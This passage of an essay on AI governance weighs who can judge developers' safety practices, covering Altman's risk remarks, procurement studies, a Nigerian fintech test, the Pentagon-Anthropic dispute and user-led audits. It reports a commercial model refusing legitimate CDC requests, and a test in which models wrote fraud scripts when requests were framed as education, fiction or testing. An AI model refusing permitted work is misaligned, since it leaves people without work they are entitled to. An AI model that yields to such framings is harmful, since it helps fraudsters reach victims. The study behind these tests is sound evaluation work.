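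*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) applies the knowledge argument to a program that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare. The program applies written legal rules, so it is much simpler than a chatbot. The city publishes a register that lists the program's data, the laws it applies and the procedure for complaints. Eight people from the city's staff, ombudsmen's offices and civil society organisations helped map how the whole system worked. They revealed possible hazards that the researchers couldn't have found from the register alone, such as people being unable to contest a wrongful decision.

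None of the three groups consisted of welfare claimants, so the study better supports consulting people who deal with claimants' problems, much like the go-betweens Collins and Evans recommend, than consulting claimants themselves. Users have also found algorithmic harms on their own, but their knowledge also tends to be limited to particular subjects. The first premise of the knowledge argument is true of some people on some subjects, so the argument supports giving a say only to those people on those subjects.

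### A say for those who bear the risk

Collins and Evans use a thought experiment to distinguish having knowledge from having a stake in the outcome. Suppose that London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have gained much of the right to be heard as owners overnight, even though all the knowledge of sheep would have stayed with the farmers.

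The legitimacy argument starts from this kind of claim:

1. When a developer releases a model, it exposes other people to risks that they haven't agreed to bear.
2. People who bear a serious risk should have a say in whether it is taken.
3. So these people should have a say in whether the developer takes the risk, however little they know about AI.

The first premise is weakest for users. A patient who chooses to consult a chatbot has accepted some of the risk, though perhaps without understanding it. The premise is much stronger for people who lose electricity because a criminal used a model to attack the power company.

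OpenAI's Sam Altman gave an example of a developer deciding which risks others should bear in an interview with POLITICO on 4 October 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future* reports that, when asked where he differed from Anthropic and Dario Amodei, he said there was "a lot of daylight" between them and that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and for people having agency.

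Altman's remark was less sweeping in the full interview than in the headlines. Free Press Journal's *'Some Harm Is an Acceptable Price for AI's Benefits'* reports that he was rejecting a bargain in which society restricts AI in return for a guarantee of no major hacks, misuse or scams. He expected people to do far more good than harm with AI. He also said he did not accept the most extreme risks, including a serious loss of control over AI. Tom's Guide took this to mean that he doubts such risks are real, but SiliconANGLE reports that he worries about AI escaping human control.

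Altman was not arguing against all regulation either. Reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν (OpenAI) στο POLITICO*, a Greek account of the interview, notes that OpenAI's lobbyists had recently supported a proposal in the US House of Representatives to make leading AI companies accept outside safety evaluators.

Even on this more careful reading, Altman was judging which harms are acceptable. He treated scams and some hacks as acceptable, but not loss of control. Evidence could support or undermine his forecast that the good will greatly outweigh the harm, but the forecast doesn't settle whether benefits to one person justify harm to another. If a chatbot saves a million people an hour each and helps a fraudster empty a pensioner's bank account, the benefits may outweigh the harm overall, but they go to people other than the pensioner.

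Any developer that releases a model, including Anthropic, makes a judgement like this. A cautious developer makes one too, because people who would have benefited from a model lose out when it is withheld. Altman was unusual mainly in saying so openly. In 2025 he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that philosophers and ethicists had informed the rules for ChatGPT's behavior, but that he and OpenAI's board made the final decision (Fortune, 2025). He added that he was the person to hold accountable.

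Illinois governor JB Pritzker said Sam Altman shouldn't be choosing for humanity which bad things it has to accept, according to Cybernews' *Sam Altman’s AI harms remark draws fierce backlash*. Austin (2026) pointed out in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice.

As New Global Politics argues, democracy includes deciding matters of public concern together, through a fair procedure. Altman could answer that wide access to AI gives people a say, because they decide for themselves how to use it. In the same interview, which Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) quotes at greater length, he said the technology "has to be democratized and put into people's hands". But while access gives users control over their own conversations, it gives the pensioner no control over what the fraudster does with the same model.

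### Who counts as affected?

The second premise of the legitimacy argument is a version of the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political philosopher Robert Goodin examined the principle in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), where he asked how a democracy decides who belongs to it. It can't settle this by a vote, because somebody would first have to decide who could vote.

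Giving a vote to everyone a decision affects is circular, because who is affected depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. For example, releasing a model affects the victims of its misuse, while shelving it affects patients who would have had better care. Goodin concluded that the principle has to cover everyone whom any possible decision could affect, which would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Since this is hardly practical, he also considered alternatives, such as making a community compensate the outsiders it harms.

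A different objection is that being affected by a decision doesn't always entitle someone to a say in it. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagines four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice affects all of them deeply, but none has a right to vote on it. We can deal with such cases by limiting the principle to serious harms that people have a claim not to suffer. The rejected suitors had no claim to the marriage, but the power company's customers have a claim not to be harmed by an attack on their supply.

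This narrower principle works fairly well for the hospital's chatbot. The people at serious risk are mostly patients, those who care for them and others who need the hospital, so identifiable groups could speak for them. The principle doesn't help much with a model that might enable a pandemic or escape human control, because the risk could reach everyone. A farmer in Kenya would have as much at stake as an engineer in San Francisco, and even a law passed by the US Congress would leave the farmer without a vote.

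The boundary problem is therefore worst for the risks that matter most. But it doesn't justify leaving the decision to the developer, because one company's executives and board are a poor substitute for everyone on Earth. It does rule out some ways of having a say, such as giving each person a veto. Nobody could then release anything or even drive a car, since driving puts pedestrians at risk. Pedestrians have a say over driving mostly through the governments that set speed limits and license drivers. For a global risk, people might have to rely on an agreement between governments, such as a treaty.

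### Does knowing better give someone the right to decide?

The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing better than others doesn't give someone a right to rule them. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them. But a doctor may know that a patient should exercise more without having the authority to make the patient do it. The same reasoning applies if a developer argues that its staff understand the risks better than voters or governments do.

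Estlund argues that political authority needs a justification acceptable to every reasonable point of view. People can reasonably disagree about who is wisest, and they can also suspect that a knowledgeable group shares a bias nobody has identified. For example, AI engineers may know more about AI than the rest of the public but also be more enthusiastic about technology on average. Someone could accept that they are experts and still object to letting them decide how much risk everyone should bear.

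The point applies to outsiders too. The Cumbrian farmers were right about fenced sheep, but this didn't entitle them to set the legal limit for caesium in lamb. Estlund also thinks competence matters. He defends democracy partly because he thinks it tends to make better decisions than random choice, so his argument doesn't support a public vote on a content filter's settings.

Estlund was writing about governments, which give orders and expect people to obey. A developer doesn't order anyone to use its model, and the hospital can buy a different one, so the comparison with political authority is weak for customers. The comparison is stronger for people who can't avoid the risk by refusing to buy the product, because the developer has in effect decided for them whether to accept it.

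### The case against democratising AI

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He thinks the call rests on weak grounds, because AI does not create the kind of demand for legitimacy that public participation would meet. He also thinks participation would duplicate existing institutions, use a lot of resources in ways that lead to injustice, create its own moral problems, and be the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompted the call. He would rather make the agencies that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

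The objection about weak grounds is persuasive for many decisions. A hospital, for example, doesn't need public approval for its chatbot's tone of voice. The objection is less persuasive when a developer exposes strangers to serious harm, because they can reasonably ask who authorised it.

Participation would duplicate existing institutions only if those institutions already did the job, and in the United States in October 2026 they did only part of it. A few states had passed laws, but the federal accord on AI safety was voluntary. Austin complains that executives and officials were making major decisions in private and without political accountability. Himmelreich could agree with much of this, since he recommends better public agencies. He argues mainly against broad, direct participation, so a person can accept his argument and still think that elected governments, not developers, should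 set the limits on risk.

The objection about resources is harder to answer. Taking part in decisions takes time, and people with money and free evenings have more of it. One response is to ask a small group chosen by lot, as in the citizens' assembly that the political theorist Hélène Landemore has proposed. Another is to rely on people whose job is to represent others. De Troya and colleagues, citing Himmelreich, suggest working with ombudsmen and civil society organisations instead of asking claimants to do the work themselves. Such representatives save people time, but they may not want the same things as the people they represent.

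In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) respond to sceptics more generally, identifying eight plausible arguments against democratising AI that they consider misconceptions. They also note that people still disagree about what democratising AI means. Altman uses the word for wide access, while Himmelreich criticises wide participation, so a good argument against one may not apply to the other. Zimmermann and colleagues accept that democratisation may have drawbacks, so they are mainly warning against dismissing it too soon.

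### Which questions do the arguments reach?

The knowledge argument is mostly about effectiveness. People on the spot can say that a measure won't work with these sheep or these patients. They can help a little with verification by noticing when an official answer doesn't match the question, but they usually can't check what happens inside a ministry or a developer. Their knowledge doesn't settle what is acceptable, although it can show who would be worse off.

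The legitimacy argument gives people a claim to a say on acceptability, meaning how much risk others may impose on them. It doesn't help them answer the verification and effectiveness questions, but it gives them a reason to demand trustworthy answers, since they can't sensibly accept a risk that someone has misdescribed to them. For example, people who live beside a railway should have a say in whether nuclear fuel travels past their homes, but they need independent engineers to tell them what was missing from the crash test.

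## What can deployers judge, and what do they want?

A deployer knows its own setting, as the Cumbrian farmers knew theirs. It also has two advantages that the farmers lacked: it can try a product before committing itself, and it can refuse to pay. A hospital that wants a chatbot for its patients might assess suppliers in six steps:

1. It sends possible suppliers a questionnaire.
2. It reads the documents they send back, such as test results, security certificates and the developer's safety reports.
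3. It tries the chatbot on its own material, for example on questions that patients have put to its pharmacists.
4. It negotiates a contract that sets out what the supplier must do, what the hospital may do with the model, and who pays if something goes wrong.
5. Once the chatbot is running, staff read samples of its conversations and count complaints.
6. If they find a fault, they complain to the supplier, and if that doesn't work they switch to another one.

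The questionnaire and documents contain only what the supplier chooses to disclose, whereas the trial and monitoring give the hospital its own evidence. The hospital can use the contract and the threat of leaving to demand changes, although a supplier may not care much about losing a small customer.

### What suppliers write on the form

Some of the best evidence about questionnaires comes from local government in the United States. In 2023, state and local agencies formed the GovAI Coalition (not the research organisation GovAI), which wrote an AI FactSheet for suppliers to fill in. The FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data, performance and intended use, and more than 300 public bodies have used it.

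In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 sheets that suppliers had completed by October 2025. They also interviewed nine people from suppliers and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in all. Two of the researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3 (substantive information).

Suppliers were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets got the top score for this. Twenty-two sheets got the lowest score on training data. One supplier wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images" without saying what they showed, and another said only that it had collected its data by proprietary methods. In ten more sheets, suppliers named the type of data but rarely explained how they got it or which people it described.

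Answers about performance were no better. Twenty-one sheets gave no results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. One supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". A buyer can't interpret that figure without seeing the test, because a chatbot might get 90% on questions about opening hours and far less on questions about drug doses. No supplier reported results on a publicly available dataset, so buyers couldn't easily compare products.

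The interviews help explain these gaps. The coalition publishes completed sheets in a searchable registry, so suppliers treated them partly as advertisements. Some feared that competitors would use public records requests to learn their methods. Others couldn't answer because they had built their product on another company's model, such as GPT-4, and didn't know what data that company had used.

The last reason matters most for judging developers. A city that buys a chatbot may contract with a small software firm rather than OpenAI or Anthropic, and that firm may know little more about the developer's safety practices than the city does.

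The coalition checks the sheets mainly for completeness, not accuracy, and leaves each buying agency to interpret the answers. Agency staff acknowledged that they might lack the expertise to do so, and one wanted no technical detail, only to know how the product would solve the problem. Agencies therefore often relied on security certificates, which are evidence of how a company runs its operations but not of whether its model is accurate or biased.

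Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that agencies use the sheet as a way to start a conversation, not as a technical evaluation. For example, one supplier wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review. A buyer could then ask who reviews what. They also suggest that agencies tell each other about their experiences with suppliers. A past customer knows how the product performed and has less reason than the supplier to exaggerate.

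Like the Future of Life Institute's grades, the scores partly reflect how much companies disclose rather than how good their practices are. The researchers also partnered with the coalition's leaders, which gave them good access but may have made them more inclined to see value in the form. Even so, a buyer holding one of the 21 sheets without results had no figures for judging the product.

### What a trial adds

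A deployer can rely less on such answers by testing the product itself. In *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems*, Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho (2026) tested six commercial models for use by Nigerian fintech companies, which offer banking and payments through software. In March 2026, Nigeria's central bank ordered banks and payment companies to adopt automated systems against money laundering and fraud. It required yearly audits afterwards but didn't specify any tests before purchase.

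In one test, the researchers checked whether a model could tell genuine messages from scams. They wrote 150 messages: 66 genuine ones in the style of alerts from real Nigerian banks, 58 scams, and 26 that were merely suspicious. A specialist in Nigerian fintech security checked every label, because banks there routinely send some messages that look odd to an outsider.

Each model labelled the messages under three conditions. In one, it had no system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer gives a model). In another, it had a general prompt to refuse harmful requests and classify messages responsibly. In the third, it had a prompt that named Nigerian institutions and described how to recognise local fraud.

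With no system prompt, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrongly flagged 54 of the 66 genuine messages (81.8%) as suspicious or fraudulent. It wrongly flagged 39.4% with the general prompt and 48.5% with the Nigerian prompt. Adding local detail therefore didn't improve on the general prompt for this model, though the two results differ by only six messages.

Other models wrongly flagged far fewer genuine messages with the Nigerian prompt. Grok 3 Mini flagged 9.1% of them and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 6.1%. But Llama missed about a quarter of the scams under every condition, so a company that looked only at false alarms would have chosen a poor fraud detector.

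The researchers also sent each model 160 requests for fraudulent material, such as a script for tricking a phone company into handing over someone's number. Some requests were direct, and others were framed as education, fiction or internal testing. The table gives the share of requests for which each model produced usable fraud material.

| Model | No system prompt | General prompt | Nigerian prompt |
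|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 21.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.3% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek Chat V3 | 55.0% | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78.1% | 4.4% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.0% | 86.3% | 58.1% |
| Mistral Small | 99.4% | 3.1% | 0.6% |

For most of these models, a few sentences from the deployer made more difference than the choice of model. So part of what looks like a developer's safety practice depends on the deployer. With the general prompt, Mistral Small almost stopped writing scams but still flagged 45.5% of genuine bank messages. A company that relied on standard safety benchmarks would not have seen this problem, because those benchmarks contain no Nigerian bank alerts.

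Running all the tests cost less than $2.50 in model usage fees. That excludes the researchers' time and knowledge of Nigerian fraud, which a small company might find harder to pay for. But the researchers have published the classification messages and testing tools, so other companies can reuse them.

The results are a poor guide to how AI performs in Nigerian banks generally. The researchers wrote the messages themselves, in English only, although scammers also use Nigerian Pidgin. One person scored all the responses to the fraud requests. None of the six models was among the most capable of 2026. The test included 66 genuine messages, which is enough to identify a model that gets most of them wrong but too few to detect rare mistakes.

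### What a buyer can't fix

If a trial reveals a fault in a model that the buyer can't change, the buyer can still adjust the model's outputs. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested how much this would help a public college in Ontario, Canada. The college uses purchased software to predict which new students are at risk of not finishing, and advisers use the predictions to decide whom to contact. Staff can see the scores but little of how the software produces them.

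The researchers couldn't experiment on the working system, so they trained a similar model on the college's records of 168,550 students and worked on it only from the outside. They tried six methods that the research literature recommends for making scores fairer under that restriction. One relabels borderline cases according to the student's group, and another sets a separate threshold for each group.

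The methods moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing them. Two favoured groups that were already better off, because the researchers' versions used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. Small, marginalised groups remained poorly served.

An invented example shows how the figures can improve while the service gets worse. Suppose that 20 of 100 younger students and 50 of 100 older students will drop out, and the software correctly identifies them all. It flags more of the older students, so it fails a test called statistical parity, which requires the same share of flags in each group. The college then adjusts the scores so that the software flags 35 students in each group. The college's dashboard now shows perfect parity, but advisers contact 15 younger students who don't need help and miss 15 older students who do.

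McConvey and colleagues call this fairness theatre, though they don't think anyone intends to deceive. When groups drop out at different rates, no method can give every group the same share of flags, the same error rates and scores that mean the same thing, so someone has to choose between these aims. The college can make that choice only by adjusting the scores, while the supplier decides which data to use and what the model should optimise.

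The study covers one college, and the researchers couldn't check whether their model's predictions matched the real model's, so its exact error rates may not apply elsewhere. The finding about the buyer's position is more general, since any customer who sees only the scores has the same few options. A hospital can rewrite its chatbot's instructions or add a filter, but it can't retrain the developer's model.

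A stronger contract might help, for example by giving the college a right to audit the system. But research that McConvey and colleagues cite found that a few companies dominate educational software, which leaves a single college with little bargaining power. Audit rights are also often useless in practice, because the system is complex and the supplier doesn't cooperate. An independent audit that many buyers could rely on would spare each of them this negotiation.

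### What European law asks of deployers

The European Union's AI Act gives duties to deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people for credit, mark exams or decide which emergency patients to treat first. Under Article 26, deployers must follow the supplier's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, make sure their input data suits the system's purpose, and monitor the system. They must keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities.

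Article 27 of the EU AI Act applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, these deployers must assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The assessment covers who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system and how people can complain. Deployers must also send the results to the authorities, but the article doesn't require them to consult the people affected.

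These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including all those in Article 27, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Both articles concern the deployer's own use of the system. A hospital could comply with them while taking the developer's word about how it trained, tested and secured the model. The Act also doesn't class systems for detecting financial fraud as high-risk, as Uduimoh and colleagues point out, so these articles wouldn't require a European bank to test for false alarms like those in the Nigerian study.

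### When the deployer wants weaker safeguards

A deployer that can test a safeguard may still have no reason to want a stronger one. A fintech company has good reason to check for false alarms, because its own customers will complain about them, but less reason to check whether its chatbot will write a script for stealing from people who bank elsewhere.

Deployers are also more likely to notice a safeguard that is too strict than one that is too weak. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of its requests. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic then worked with the agency and other companies to make the model suitable for the agency's work. The refusals interrupted legitimate tasks,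 so the agency had a strong reason to report them, but it would probably never have known if the model had helped a criminal elsewhere.

Such complaints are useful, and a filter that blocks disease researchers is faulty. But a developer that listened only to its customers would hear mostly about safeguards that get in their way.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026, the Pentagon, one of the world's most powerful deployers, tried to make Anthropic give up two of its limits. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version called Claude Gov. The Pentagon knew the company well. One of its agencies had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret projects, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

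Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept these two.

Anthropic argued that today's AI was not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that using it this way would put soldiers and civilians at risk. It thought that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law didn't address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Anthropic said that operational decisions belonged to the military, and that Anthropic's own limits concerned broad areas of use.

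Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. The Pentagon did object to letting a supplier decide. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic at a meeting on 24 February that its concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department.

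In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute think tank, Thayer (2026) makes a practical case for the Pentagon, arguing that the military can't be sure what it can rely on if a supplier of essential software keeps control over some lawful uses. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, was blunter in a CNBC interview on 20 November, reported in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which are what military suppliers do. Those restrictions are broader than the two limits in the court record, so he may have had earlier terms in mind.

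Anthropic knew more about how its model fails, and the Pentagon knew more about how the military fights. Whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon is a question about effectiveness, so they could in principle have settled it with tests. Anthropic says the Pentagon didn't take up its offer of joint research on reliability.

How much surveillance Americans should accept is an acceptability question, on which neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic has special expertise. The Pentagon can reply that it answers to an elected president and to laws passed by Congress, while nobody elected Anthropic. This is a serious argument for letting the government set limits on its own conduct. It is weaker if the law doesn't yet address what the technology can do, and it doesn't apply to foreign civilians, who can't vote in American elections.

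The limits were also hard to enforce. Anthropic had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use of Claude Gov and couldn't see directly how the Pentagon used it. It largely had to trust the Pentagon, which had spent 18 months checking Anthropic. Since the Pentagon also said it didn't want the prohibited uses, the dispute seems to have been more about who would decide in future than about anything the Pentagon was about to do.

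At the February meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

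### Two courts disagree

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company in August, and a month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains where the rulings conflict and is openly critical of the appeals court.

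| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| Could Anthropic interfere with Claude? | It had no access after delivery, and the government had no real basis for fearing sabotage | It trained the model and could in theory send updates, which was enough |
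| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because contract talks had failed |

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws, but they give incompatible accounts of the government's motive. Lin noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security just before he labelled it a danger, and that the Pentagon kept pursuing a contract afterwards. The appeals court's majority thought the security concern reasonable and worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

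According to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon's original risk assessment relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into its models after delivery. By August the government had backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Either a department with enormous resources had misunderstood who controlled software it had used for a year, or, as the ruling implies, it had reached its verdict for other reasons. In both cases, this deployer was not a dependable judge of a developer it was quarrelling with.

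The people who might suffer from surveillance or autonomous weapons were not parties to the case. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed possible financial harm to "a single private company" against having judges manage the military's choice of AI in wartime, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Outsiders had no part in negotiating the contract, but they could submit written arguments to the judges. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from retired military officers, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

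On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. No decision appeared in news reports up to 3 December 2026, so the designation upheld in September remained in force. Contractors may therefore have to report their use of Anthropic's products in Pentagon work, and stop that use if the Pentagon tells them to.

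Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, and most deployers who dislike a developer can do no more than choose another. But a buyer as large as the Pentagon can weaken safety practices even through ordinary buying decisions. If it switches to companies that don't raise such concerns, other developers have a reason not to raise them.

### Large and small deployers

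A deployer's resources matter most for verification. A trial on local data takes few resources, but examining a developer's staff, security and records takes time and bargaining power.

| Question | Well-resourced deployer | Small deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer do what it says? | Partly. It can vet the company and demand its own version of a model, but it still relies on the developer's account of training | Hardly at all. It has forms, certificates and the supplier's word |
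| Do the practices reduce harm? | Yes for common faults in its own service, but not for misuse elsewhere | Much the same on a smaller scale, if it has suitable test material and staff who can recognise a wrong answer |
| Is the remaining risk acceptable? | It can decide what risk to take itself, and press the developer to change its terms | It can decide what risk to take itself, mostly by accepting or refusing the offer |

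Small deployers could narrow the gap on effectiveness by sharing tests. The GovAI Coalition has more than 600 member organisations, and if each contributed a few questions from its own work, a small town could test a chatbot on thousands of cases, more than it could write alone. But the members would still mostly test for faults that affect public agencies. They would have little reason to test whether the same model helps someone attack a power company in another country.

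## What do users notice that experts miss?

A deployer's staff test a model on the cases they can think of. Users bring other cases and sometimes find a fault that both the developer and the deployer missed. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 examples of this from search engines, translation tools, a credit card and other products. It divides the process into four stages: someone notices a problem in ordinary use, they tell others about it, people test possible explanations, and in some cases the company changes its product.

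### How Twitter's users tested its photo cropping

In September 2020, a PhD student called Colin Madland posted a picture on Twitter of himself and a Black colleague side by side, to show that the video-calling service Zoom had failed to recognise his colleague's face. Twitter automatically cropped wide pictures to make previews, and this preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He flipped the picture so that the two changed places and posted it again, but the preview still showed only him.

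Other users then ran their own tests. One put Senator Mitch McConnell, who is white, at one end of a long picture and Barack Obama at the other. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested the algorithm might be picking out his red tie, so they swapped the men's ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. People also varied the background and contrast, and tried cartoon characters and dogs.

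*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) describes what Twitter did after the press took up the story. Twitter apologised and explained that the algorithm looked for the part of a picture most likely to draw people's eyes. In May 2021 it removed the algorithm. It also published the code and held a competition for outsiders to find other biases in it.

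One weakness of the users' tests was that people are more likely to share a striking result than a dull one. Swapping the ties ruled out one explanation, but it couldn't show how often the algorithm cut out darker-skinned people. Researchers later measured the algorithm's effects on different racial and gender groups, which provided stronger evidence for the complaint.

Twitter said it had tested its image-cropping algorithm for bias before using it. According to Shen and colleagues, the tests missed the bias because people used the feature in ways the team hadn't anticipated. For example, a tester could get perfect results on thousands of photographs that each show one person and still not know which of two people the algorithm would cut out of a photograph showing both.

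More effort doesn't always solve this. A team at another company spent months reducing racial and gender bias in software that captions pictures. After the release, the team, which hadn't thought to check for religious bias, learned that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches.

### A faulty output and the practice behind it

Twitter's users could show that the previews were lopsided, but they couldn't tell what had gone wrong inside the company. Its staff might have skipped an obvious test, or run sensible tests that missed this fault. To find out, someone would have to see the test plan and results.

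In other cases, users were surer of the cause than their evidence allowed.

| Product | What users saw | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp, a review site | Good reviews of their businesses disappeared after they refused to buy advertising | Nearly 700 lawsuits, none successful; nobody proved bias |
| Booking.com, a hotel site | The lowest possible marks produced a score of 2.5 out of 10 | Little publicity; the company later lowered the minimum to 1 |
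| Apple Card, a credit card | A man got 20 times his wife's credit limit | Wide publicity; the state regulator found no illegal discrimination |

Yelp's business owners got much more attention than Booking.com's users, even though the users were right and the owners didn't prove their case. The owners had more at stake, and Yelp had a forum where they could compare experiences. But some people on that forum suggested that Yelp was filtering out reviewers who looked fake, such as those with no picture and few friends. The owners couldn't easily rule this out because they couldn't see how the filter worked.

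The couple in the Apple Card case were right that their credit limits differed. New York's financial regulator investigated for about a year and a half and blamed poor management of the card's launch, not discrimination. A journalist objected that the regulator's methods fell well short of modern algorithm audits, so the finding may not settle the question. The remaining dispute was about how the bank made its decisions, which customers could not examine.

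Many similar reports from users can reveal a pattern that a single bad answer can't, but they are still weak evidence about whether the developer was careless.

### From one complaint to a systematic test

A developer can easily dismiss a single complaint as a fluke. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) presents IndieLabel, a tool designed to help people without technical training show that a fault is widespread. The paper tests it on Perspective API, which websites use to score how toxic a comment is.

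An IndieLabel user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale. IndieLabel combines these ratings with those of the people who labelled Perspective's training data to predict how the user would rate a much larger set. It then shows where Perspective disagrees with the predictions, and the user picks examples and writes a report. Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) reports that auditing several topics takes about half an hour.

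Seventeen people tried it and found some faults that formal audits had already identified, as well as others that had received less attention, such as Perspective missing veiled forms of hate and flagging slurs that the groups they targeted have reclaimed. These results depend partly on predicted ratings, so a developer would still want to check the examples by hand.

Some participants objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others wanted it banned completely. They disagreed about what is acceptable, so a better test won't settle it.

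### Some users can see a fault that others can't

Public schools in Hawai'i have to teach Hawaiian culture and language, and many teachers there use chatbots to prepare lessons. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (Zhao, Cha and colleagues, 2026), researchers held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators at two elementary schools in March 2025. The researchers showed the educators real outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini.

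The researchers showed teachers a maths puzzle about picking pineapples. Most found it offensive because pineapple plantations played a part in the colonisation of Hawai'i, but some in the second workshop saw no bias in it. The researchers also showed an inaccurate picture of an *ʻohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth. Teachers in the second workshop said they had never heard of one, so they could not tell that the picture was wrong. A Native Hawaiian teacher in the fourth workshop rejected the picture and said that many new teachers from the mainland would use it "without thinking twice".

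The researchers chose these examples and opened each workshop with a talk that covered bias in AI, so the results don't show how often teachers would notice such faults unprompted. But everyone heard the same talk, which makes the differences between teachers more informative. Those differences fit Collins and Evans's view that experience counts only where it is relevant. All the participants knew about teaching, but only some knew enough about Hawaiian culture to recognise these faults.

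Some teachers had already found errors without help. One had asked ChatGPT to organize traditional stories for the school year and noticed that it had confused two about Māui, one in which he finds the islands and another in which he captures the sun. A general test of factual accuracy would probably not include these stories, and it might handle them badly if it did, because tellers have their own versions. Teachers in one workshop therefore wanted to know who had taught a source's author, which they thought was a better guide to whether they could trust the source.

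Zhao and colleagues propose a shared database in which teachers flag outputs and more experienced community members check the flags. The teachers disagreed about who should run it. Those in one workshop favoured state education officials, those in another wanted no government involvement, and those in a third preferred to leave it to each school.

### What a rating leaves out

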